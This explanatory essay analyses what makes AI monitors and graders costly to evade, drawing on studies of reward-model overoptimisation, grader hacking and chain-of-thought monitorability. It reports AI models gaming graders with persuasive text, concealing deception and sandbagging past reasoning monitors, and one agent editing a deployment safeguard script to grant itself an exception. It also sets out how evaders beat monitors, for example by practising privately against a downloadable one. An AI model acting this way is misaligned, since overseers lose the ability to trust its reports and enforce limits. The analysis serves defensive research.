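A monitor's skill depends on more than the general ability measured by time horizons and Chatbot Arena ratings, because a defender can also train a model specifically to monitor. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* reports that a small open model with 27 billion parameters, trained to detect AI agents that pursue hidden aims, did better at this than several small commercial models that had only been given instructions, and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger commercial model. In Engels's terms, the training raised the monitor's rating without changing its general ability.

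Changing the monitoring procedure is less reliable. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared procedures, such as questioning the agent or having models debate its conduct, across five models. GPT-4o improved a great deal with one form of debate, while GPT-5 did well just by reading the record. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three, gained less than GPT-4o from every procedure. A company that can't afford a capable monitor may therefore be unable to compensate with a better procedure.

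Both sides can use specialised training. Whoever controls an evader can train it to complete side tasks and avoid detection, which nobody had done with METR's agents. METR thinks such training could substantially improve their performance and might change the trends it observed. If training raises the evader's rating by as much as the monitor's, the monitor's lead is the same as before either was trained. A monitor that wins 76% of the time today would win only 24% if the evader gained 400 rating points from such training and the monitor gained none.

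## Does a larger grader withstand more training pressure?

METR's agents had instructions to avoid detection, but a model can also learn to get past a monitor without anyone intending it. Developers often train a language model by having another model, the grader, score its answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, including any bad answers that the grader scores highly by mistake. The effort needed to evade the grader is then the amount of optimisation it takes before the scores stop tracking the true quality of the answers.

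### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether larger graders withstand more training pressure in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they defined true quality as the score of one "gold" grader with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller graders, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold grader, using up to 90,000 pairs of answers it had compared. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller grader's score and measured how the gold score changed.

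The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the one with the highest score is chosen. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself, step by step. With both methods, the gold score first rose along with the small grader's score, then fell.

To compare amounts of optimisation, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using the KL divergence. For each answer the optimised model gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely that answer has become, and average the results. If every answer is now ten times as likely as before, the KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.3 units, called nats. It grows with the square of a small change, so its square root, d, behaves more like an ordinary distance. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

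KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats, a distance of 2.4.

Two formulas fitted the gain in the gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − β·ln d)

Roughly, α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the grader's mistakes then reduce it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fit up to n = 60,000. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the grader was trained on. For example, a grader might learn that longer answers tend to be better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

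Under best-of-n, each extra unit of distance adds α − 2βd to the gain. Quality therefore peaks where this reaches zero, at

d = α/(2β)

and the gain there is α²/(4β). At twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. In the paper's plots β falls smoothly as the grader gets larger, so the peak comes later and is higher. With α fixed at 1 and invented values of β, the formulas give these results.

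| β | Distance at the peak | Answers needed to get there | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 150 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.167 | 3.0 | 22,000 | 1.50 |

Cutting β by a third moves the peak only half as far again, but reaching it takes about 150 times as many answers. This looks like a change in kind, but it comes from how inefficient best-of-n is. Under reinforcement learning the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the peak is at

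d = e^(α/β − 1)

If α is three times β, a 10% cut in β moves the peak about 40% further out, which takes about 40% more steps.

A larger grader therefore postpones the failure and allows more improvement before it, but the formulas still predict an eventual decline for any β above zero. In the experiments, β fell by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the grader's size, a trend that would bring it to zero at some finite size. The small graders, however, were copying a model of 6 billion parameters, and a perfect copy would have no mistakes to exploit. Nobody knows what size of grader, if any, could copy human judgement perfectly.

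A developer can also replace the grader during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the developer trains a fresh grader k times, and α and β stay the same each time, the gain rises by β·d·ln k. The peak is then k times as far out, so the defender gets a slope of 1 from new graders. They expect this to fail for large k and did not test it.

Dropping the separate grader does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

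### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data behind a grader affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. If the grader learned from M comparisons, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how widely the quality of answers varies and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to any one question. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Once the KL divergence passes ln(1 + 2pM), more optimisation can't raise the ceiling, and it may do harm.

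Best-of-n uses about ln n − 1 nats, so the number of answers worth generating grows at most in proportion to M. The paper also proves that, with well-chosen comparisons, this number can grow with the square root of M. The slope, with data as the defender's resource, is therefore between 0.5 and 1. The ceiling on quality rises much more slowly. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

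Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold grader of 70 billion parameters and imitators of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest imitator, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, ln M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained only 57%. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact formula.

### Size within and between families

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) follows the failure step by step on school mathematics problems. A grader saw a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and judged whether the solution was right. Wang set each grader's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start. The table shows what happened when a model with half a billion parameters trained against seven graders. Before training, the model solved 33% of the test problems.

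| Grader | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Steps until rejections of wrong answers fell by 30% | Problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 14 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 17 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 49 | 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 45% | 91% | 19 | 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 23 | 30% |
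| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 17 | 21% |

In every family, the larger grader withstood more training steps and ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. The largest Qwen grader was five times the size of the smallest and lasted 3.5 times as many steps, a log-log slope of about 0.8. For Llama and OLMo the slope was about 0.2. Family mattered as much as size, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo grader did no better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen one. The slopes are rough because the models are small and each pairing had only two to four runs.

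The model learned very little mathematics under any of the graders, but the graders were only part of the cause. When Wang replaced the grader with the answer key, the model still solved only 32% of the problems at step 150. The weaker graders caused the fall to 9% or 2%.

A grader's own quality mattered more than its lead over the model in training. Wang compared the half-billion-parameter model under the 3-billion Qwen grader, which was 6.3 times its size, with a 1.5-billion model under the 7-billion grader, which was 4.9 times its size. The 3-billion grader had the larger lead but lost 30% of its rejections 2.6 times sooner. Gao and colleagues likewise found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance.

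In Panfilov's experiments, by contrast, the attacker's ability mattered as much as the target's. This is probably because Panfilov's attackers were working out how to persuade the target, while the models here only drifted towards whatever scored well. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may no longer hold once models can actively manipulate a grader. Wang's 12 pairings are also too few to separate the effects of a grader's quality and its lead.

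### Graders that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained graders on scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that served as the gold grader. With graders that gave a score straight away, they got the same result as Gao and colleagues. Every model ended with nearly perfect scores from its own grader and poor ones from the gold grader. Increasing the grader's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed this failure and raised the peak gold score, but didn't prevent the failure.

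Graders that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem. The gold grader's scores for models trained against them kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Longer reasoning also helped, as graders that used about 980 tokens per answer produced models with higher gold scores than graders that used 40 or 200.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether it would withstand training pressure. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold grader, a 14-billion-parameter grader without reasoning scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader scored 85.9, yet only training against the smaller one produced models that the gold grader rated highly. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader that had not been trained on the gold grader's reasoning scored 86.0, but training against it also failed to produce models that the gold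 grader rated highly.

When the researchers then read the answers, they found that one of the models, with 8 billion parameters, had learned to get high scores by writing text that persuaded graders without doing what the user had asked. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold grader still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn against the tactic. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, also scored them highly. On a public test of creative writing that uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

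This training succeeded by the measure that Gao and colleagues used, because the gold score never fell. The reasoning graders increased the optimisation needed to find an exploitable mistake, and stronger graders shared the mistake that training eventually found. A test that stopped at 700 steps would have missed it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also concludes that more capacity to reason does not necessarily make a grader more robust.

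Another way to strengthen a grader is to give it help that improves along with the model in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as grader. In some runs the model also learned to act as a critic, arguing to the grader that the model's own solution was wrong. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the grader. Accuracy then fell without the critic but held steady with it.

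When Kenton and colleagues weakened the grader by stopping it from reasoning at length, the failure came sooner. Letting the model reply to its critic made up for most of the difference. But the critic also trains against the grader, and in early runs without a word limit it learned to win almost every time by writing at length. The researchers think a critic will exploit the grader unless something restrains it.

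### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Since monitors catch more when they can read a model's reasoning, a developer might want to penalise the model whenever its reasoning shows signs of cheating. In 2025 OpenAI researchers tried this with a model learning programming tasks that it could sometimes pass by cheating. The penalty reduced visible intentions to cheat more than it reduced cheating.

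The model can avoid a penalty from the monitor either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and training rewards both equally. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks before training and the monitor catches 90. After training, it cheats on 60 and the monitor catches 6. The developer sees cheating fall by 93%, but it actually fell by 40%, because the monitor's catch rate dropped from 90% to 10%.

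A model can learn to obscure its reasoning without any penalty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) examines a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects. Other documents told it that a monitor would read its reasoning and that it might be shut down if the monitor found any sign of concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. The model then denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about faulty products, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. Further training made the model admit defects more often and made its remaining deceptions easier to catch, so the damage is at least partly reversible.

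### Monitors kept out of training

Without an answer key or a gold grader, a developer can't see when quality has peaked, but they can keep a second monitor out of training and use it only for checking. If the grader's score keeps rising while the second monitor's score falls, the developer knows to stop training. Monitoring a model's reasoning without ever penalising that reasoning follows the same principle.

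This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. Wang showed a 3-billion-parameter Llama grader wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen graders. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen grader hardly fooled Llama at all. Those that had fooled the two larger ones used up 7% to 36% of Llama's room for error, although some of them were correct answers that the marking software had misread. Better graders may therefore make only the mistakes that other graders also make. In Liu's experiment, GPT-4.1 was a monitor of this kind, and it failed completely. A developer who relied on it would have seen what looked like rapid progress, and only reading the answers revealed the problem.

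A held-out monitor can also become a training signal by accident. A developer that trains ten models and releases the one the monitor scores best is doing best-of-n selection with n = 10. This pressure is mild, moving the released model's answers at most 1.4 nats from those of a model picked at random. The pressure grows if the developer also changes the training method each time the monitor flags a problem and keeps the changes that reduce the flags.

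## What raises the cost of evasion besides a smarter monitor?

Keeping a monitor out of training protects it without making it smarter, because the model gets fewer chances to learn what mistakes the monitor makes. A defender can get a similar benefit against other evaders by changing what happens after the monitor catches them.

### What a capture costs the evader

Suppose each attempt costs an evader c dollars, succeeds with probability s and ends in capture with probability d. Any other attempt fails without the monitor noticing. With free retries the evader needs 1/s attempts on average, so success is certain in the end and costs an average of

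c/s

The capture rate, d, makes no difference here. If each capture costs the evader k dollars, perhaps for a new account, every attempt costs d·k more on average, and the total becomes

(c + d·k)/s

If the first capture ends the game, the evader keeps trying only until the first success or the first capture. The chance that success comes first is

s/(s + d)

Suppose each attempt costs $1 (c), succeeds 1% of the time (s) and is caught 50% of the time (d), and each capture costs the evader $20 (k). Evasion then costs $1,100 on average, compared with $100 if captures cost nothing. If the first capture is final, the evader succeeds only about 2% of the time, regardless of budget. The monitor's error rates are the same in all three cases, but an evader who can keep paying will eventually succeed only in the first two.

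A fixed penalty k for each capture multiplies the evasion cost by 1 + d·k/c, where d is the probability of capture and c is the cost of an attempt. The multiplier is 11 in this example, and the penalty doesn't change the slope as long as d stays the same. A ban stops an evader only if they can't return under another name. An evader with ten identities, each lost at its first capture, succeeds 18% of the time, and one with 35 succeeds half the time. If the evader can always buy another identity, a ban only makes evasion more expensive.

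Limiting retries can reduce successful attacks nearly as much as using a better model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the security company Gray Swan planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, allowing only four attempts would have cut the rate against GPT-5.6 Sol to about 8%. But some scenarios were probably much easier than others, and a limit does little where the first attempt is likely to work.

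The three formulas assume that attempts are independent and that the evader learns nothing from failing. Private practice weakens the barrier to evasion most. Suppose the evader can test methods on a monitor similar to the defender's without risking capture. At $1 an attempt and a 1% success rate, finding a method that gets past the practice monitor costs $100 on average. If half of these methods also get past the real monitor and the rest end in capture, the evader has a 50% chance of success instead of 2%. This gives defenders a reason not to rely on a monitor that anyone can download. Choosing at random between monitors also helps more against private practice than against free retries, because the evader can't learn from practice which monitor will judge the real attempt.

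Many copies of an AI agent may also run at once. The 2% ceiling applies to all the copies combined only if catching one stops the rest. If 100 copies each make one attempt before anyone reacts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

Harsh penalties also fall on innocent people whom the monitor flags by mistake. Claude Code's two-stage classifier raises false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary actions. If every action carried that risk, a one-strike rule would shut out a third of honest users within 100 actions. OpenAI starts with milder steps. It may monitor a risky-looking account more closely, give it a model that refuses more, or restrict its access to some capabilities. It suspends or bans accounts only in more serious cases.

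### What accounts and CAPTCHAs cost

For an evader on a large online platform, k is often the price of another account. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and sellers with racks of SIM cards will receive that code for anyone who pays. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, indexes the daily price of this service in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025, ranging from $0.08 in Russia to $4.93 in Japan.

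Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) reports a median asking price of $157 across 38,253 accounts advertised on 11 marketplaces. The table below applies these prices to the earlier example, with c, s and d unchanged.

| What each capture costs the evader | k | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $100 |
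| Phone verification, UK average | $0.10 | $105 |
| Phone verification, US average | $0.26 | $113 |
| Phone verification for WhatsApp, world average | $1.02 | $151 |
| Phone verification, Japanese average | $4.93 | $347 |
| Advertised social media account, median | $157 | $7,950 |

Banning a new British account adds only 5% to the cost of evasion, while banning an established one multiplies it by about 80. The advertised price of a verification can understate the real cost, because many attempts fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another.

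A ten-cent account matters more when attempts are very cheap. Suppose a spammer's only expense per attempt is 0.2 cents to have someone solve a CAPTCHA. With the same s and d, each success costs 20 cents if captures cost nothing and $5.20 if every capture costs a ten-cent account, or 26 times as much. A platform could therefore deter much low-value spam with bans that would hardly affect a well-funded political campaign.

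The price of solving CAPTCHAs fell steeply between 2007 and 2009, then held steady. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) tested eight solving services that charged between $1 and $20 per thousand. Most CAPTCHAs then showed distorted text, whereas many now also track a visitor's behavior on the page, such as mouse movements. *C-FRAME* (Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues) found services charging about $1 to $4 per thousand for these newer tests, and recorded 425,257 attempts to get past CAPTCHAs on 1,417 sites over 92 days. Although the tests had become much more sophisticated, the price of solving them still depended mainly on wages.

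Good detection can also achieve little when accounts are cheap. From June 2012 to April 2013, researchers bought 121,027 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 merchants, typically for $40 per thousand, according to an article published by the RCMP, Canada's national police. *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, by Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, reports that the researchers used what they learned to identify several million accounts that such merchants had sold, and that Twitter helped disable 95% of them. At $40 per thousand, a buyer of 1,000 accounts would have lost about $38.

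Platforms introduced phone verification partly to raise that price. Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues report in *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* that it made accounts 10 to 100 times more expensive. The published version of their study, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), found that sellers were avoiding this expense by using free internet phone numbers. Many platforms have since learned to block these numbers. Numbers from ordinary SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from those of real customers, so the better sellers need large banks of phones.

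The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. Other countries could copy those rules, but a fake Facebook account registered in one country can post about politics in another, so a strict country gets only part of the benefit. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show the country of their phone number, which makes local numbers more valuable. In the month before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

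One SIM card can also serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover its cost from the most popular apps and then sell verifications for the others at a profit. Requiring phone verification on a small platform may therefore cost evaders very little extra, because the sellers have already paid for the card.

### Letting the monitor see more

A defender can also improve detection by giving the same monitor more to read. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025; accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) measured how much a monitor gains from reading an AI agent's written reasoning. The researchers built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, in which they had an independent way of knowing what the agent had done.

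In some experiments, the agent's instructions were changed, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had influenced the answer. Others used mathematics and physics problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, and the monitor had to identify which one the agent took. A third group included programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. An agent whose program passed the tests must have cheated, and the monitor had to detect the cheating.

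They scored monitors with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = share of real cases caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80% of cases of misbehaviour and clears 95% of innocent cases scores 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random half the time scores 0.25. Unlike F1, the measure used for the Android malware detectors, this score doesn't change with how common misbehaviour is, so it makes it easier to compare agents that misbehave at different rates.

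The same property can make a monitor look more practical than it is. A monitor that catches 99% of bad runs and clears 99% of innocent ones scores 0.98. But if only one run in 10,000 is bad, it raises about 100 false alarms for each bad run it catches. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors to a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so their scores don't show how many bad runs a company could catch with a tolerable number of false alarms.

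Monitors that read only the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers, and those that read everything generally did best. METR's results for GPT-5 are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also compares monitors that spent different amounts of computation reading the work of o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Monitors did better with more computation, and the added computation helped more when they could see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI plots these results but doesn't report the slopes.

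The earlier model of unclear rules also shows how information can change a slope. Let u now be the share of violations that leave no evidence in what the monitor reads, and m the share of the rest that it overlooks. As before, letting the monitor think longer lowers only m. With invented values and free retries, the average number of tries per success is as follows.

| Evidence overlooked (m) | Actions only (u = 40%) | Actions and reasoning (u = 5%) |
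|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 17 |

Going from the first row to the second multiplies the evader's tries by 1.5 if the monitor sees only actions and by 3.6 if it also sees reasoning. If that improvement takes ten times as much thinking, the slope is about 0.2 with actions alone and 0.6 with reasoning added. The monitor is equally intelligent in both cases, so the steeper slope comes entirely from what it can read. The slope eventually flattens, because if 5% of violations leave no evidence, the evader never needs more than 20 tries on average.

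Defenders can also get more evidence by asking the agent follow-up questions about its work. Guan and colleagues found that detection improved further when the monitor was given the agent's reasoning about those questions. Giving it only the answers helped less. They also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being much easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and slightly reduces performance, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

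However, how much evidence a monitor gets depends on the agent. Guan and colleagues found no material loss of monitorability in two large training runs and were cautiously optimistic. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out what a monitor would need. Astra was also much better at controlling its reasoning. When researchers told models to reason in a particular style or avoid certain words, GPT-5.5 complied in only 1.7% of medium-length cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%.

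Astra also has less need for written reasoning. AISI estimated that, without writing anything out, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the trend that Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured, models would have needed three more years to reach about 24 minutes. The two studies used different questions, and AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems it was tested on in training. Even so, written reasoning may become a poor source of evidence much sooner than that trend implied.

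Monitoring a model's actions remains useful when the actions are themselves incriminating. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had instructions to attack a planted target. Simply telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor caught fewer of its attacks. A monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack. But if a model deliberately does badly on a test, its actions look like honest failure. When told to do this undetected on questions about dangerous knowledge, Astra got past a monitor of its reasoning at least 89% of the time, whereas the monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time.

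Developers may be able to restore some of the lost evidence. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training a model to be easier to monitor raised the detection rate on a programming test from 1.4% to 37.4%, though the monitor still missed most cases.

### How long a method keeps working

Finding a method of evasion is a one-time expense only if the method keeps working. Suppose each method costs $10,000 to find and the evader wants uninterrupted access for a year. If a method lasts the whole year, the evader pays $10,000. If the defender closes each method after a week, the evader needs 52 of them and pays $520,000. Halving the time it takes to close a method doubles the evader's yearly cost, even if the monitor is no better at recognising a new method when it first appears.

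In December 2009, a researcher's program for solving reCaptcha, a widely used CAPTCHA, became public. It solved about 18% of the challenges in the version then in use. By late January 2010, reCaptcha had changed its images again, and nobody had updated the program to handle the new ones.

Motoyama and colleagues calculated whether a solving program with such a short life could be cheaper than human workers. If the program cost $10,000 to write and succeeded 30% of the time, and workers charged $0.50 per thousand puzzles solved, it would have to produce 20 million correct answers, which takes more than 65 million attempts, before it became cheaper. If reCaptcha changed after 40 days, that would mean over 1.6 million attempts a day. The operator of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automated solving but found it "a big waste of time" because the programs stopped working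 too quickly.

Websites that used CAPTCHAs had an unusual advantage because they produced the new variants and attackers had to write software to read them, whereas defenders against spam and malware have to recognise variants that the attacker produces. Some sites already had replacement CAPTCHAs ready to deploy. Frequent failures also exposed a solver, because many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven wrong answers, and a change in a site's overall success rate suggested that someone was using one.

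Closing one method of evasion raises the cost only to that of the next cheapest method. Patching CAPTCHAs made it uneconomic to solve them with software, but evaders could still hire people to solve them for about a dollar per thousand.

AI companies also try to block evasion methods quickly, and they can use information that outsiders lack to find them. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's hidden reasoning and the internal rules for its safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 A100 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used by the attacking models. In OpenAI's benchmark tests, previously reported hacking jailbreaks no longer produced a working attack, and neither did systematic variations on known methods. The searches did find new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed.

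The result for variations matters because an evader doesn't always have to start again after a patch. In the Go experiments, adapting an old adversary to a newer KataGo took only about a tenth of the computation used to create the original adversary. If each patch covers only the exact method that the defender saw, the evader has to make only a small change each time rather than discover a new method. A patch that covers a whole family of methods may therefore be worth a few days' delay.

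Speed also matters within a single task. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned agents runs alongside the agent and can pause it after detecting something serious, but by then the agent may already have done harm.

### Removing the option

A permission limit prevents an action without judging whether it is harmful. If an agent has no access to a company's payment system, it can't make a fraudulent payment, however convincing its explanation is. The chance of success by that route, s, is zero regardless of the monitor's accuracy. Complaints to card networks had a similar effect on sellers of counterfeit software, who could still send spam freely but struggled to collect the money.

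A limit on what an agent can do has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with Astra and found 34 in which the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code from the project's main branch to be deployed. Astra edited the script that enforced this rule to add an exception, then tried to use it. A rule of this kind needs a separate system to enforce it, with permissions the agent doesn't have.

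Even then, the enforcing software may have flaws. OpenAI tested whether models could break 22 pieces of software similar to the components it uses to isolate programs and control their network access. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one and Astra broke ten. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. Permission limits can therefore also become easier to evade as models become more capable, although OpenAI does not rely on any one of these components and puts further barriers around them. If an agent could get through each of three independent barriers 45% of the time, it would get through all three only 9% of the time, but a flaw common to all three would raise that to 45%.

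Independence matters in the same way when a second monitor checks the first. If each misses 10% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they miss 5%. Guan and colleagues found a few cases in OpenAI's own training runs in which text that an agent had apparently written to impress a grader also fooled the monitor. They suggest combining monitors that see different parts of the agent's work, since persuasive text in the final answer can't influence a monitor that never reads it.

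A defender can also leave an action available but require approval for it. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask the user first, such as before making certain purchases. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often unwanted outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
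|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but made little difference to Astra, which was already more careful. But it is only an instruction, which an agent trying to evade oversight could ignore. A payment system that blocks transactions without the user's approval would give stronger protection, provided the user reads the request. That condition may not hold, since Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

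Limits also block legitimate work. Security staff often need to write a small working attack to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under OpenAI's standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. For authorised simulated attacks on a client's systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

Giving vetted users wider permissions recovers much of this value and also raises k. Someone who misuses a vetted account can lose access they had to pass identity checks to get, whereas an anonymous user can replace a basic account for a few cents. A thief who takes over a vetted account doesn't suffer that loss, which is one reason OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

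## When is it enough to make evasion expensive?

Bans and identity checks don't make misuse impossible, but they can make it cost more than most evaders stand to gain. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, gave economists their standard model of this kind of deterrence. In the model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. If an offence brings in Y, and a conviction with probability p costs the offender the equivalent of f, its expected utility is

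p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where U converts money into utility. For someone who cares only about the average gain, this simplifies to Y − p·f.

The same comparison applies to an evader who can retry freely. If the average cost per success, including the cost of captures, exceeds what a success is worth, an evader who wants a profit will stop, just as if evasion were impossible.

### Three evaders and two prices

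Suppose three evaders value a success at $50, $5,000 and $5 million, and a better monitor raises the cost of each success from $60 to $14,000. Prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard span about the same range as those two costs, though the highest is only a lower bound for one way of searching.

| Value of a success | Net gain at $60 | Net gain at $14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$10 | −$13,950 |
| $5,000 | $4,940 | −$9,000 |
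| $5 million | $4,999,940 | $4,986,000 |

The old price of evasion already deterred the first evader. Raising it more than 230-fold also deters the second, but the third still evades because it loses less than 0.3% of the gain.

How much good this does depends on how many evaders of each kind there are. Suppose there are 10,000 like the first, 100 like the second and one like the third, and each would do harm equal to their gain. If evasion costs $14,000, the monitor deters all but one of them, but that one would do five-sixths of the harm that all 10,101 would have done together. That record would be excellent for a spam filter but could be disastrous for a safeguard against biological weapons.

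The table also assumes that evaders pay the full price for every success. If $14,000 is instead the cost of finding a reusable method, the first evader breaks even after 280 uses and the second makes a profit on the third. The cost deters them only if the defender blocks the method before they break even.

### Certainty and severity

A 50% chance of losing $200 and a 10% chance of losing $1,000 both cost $100 on average. In Becker's model, the 10% chance of the larger loss is the stronger deterrent for people who dislike risk and the weaker one for people who like it. In early studies of seven felonies, using data from American states, the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment, which in this model implies that offenders like risk.

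Becker was not trying to reduce crime to zero. The essay looks for the p and f that minimise society's total loss,

L = D + C + b·p·f·O

where O is the number of offences, D is the net harm they do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. The last term is the cost of punishment. For fines b is about zero, because somebody else receives the money, and for prison it is greater than 1. A company that runs a monitor would also have to count the cost of false alarms. By this standard, a monitor is good enough when another dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

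Catching offenders is expensive, so if they are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in the model is to catch very few and punish them severely. This doesn't work against an anonymous evader who can lose at most a ten-cent account. The platform can't raise the penalty, so it has to catch more evaders or make each attempt cost more.

### Attacks that don't pay on average

Most internet users have some weakness that an attacker could exploit, yet most come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains that an attacker who targets people en masse has to profit on average, not just in particular cases. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

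Suppose each name costs $1 to find and one in 10,000 lets the attacker into an account worth $1,000. An attack on a million people costs $1 million and brings in $100,000. The attacker loses $900,000, although attacking only the 100 people whose accounts were opened would have been profitable.

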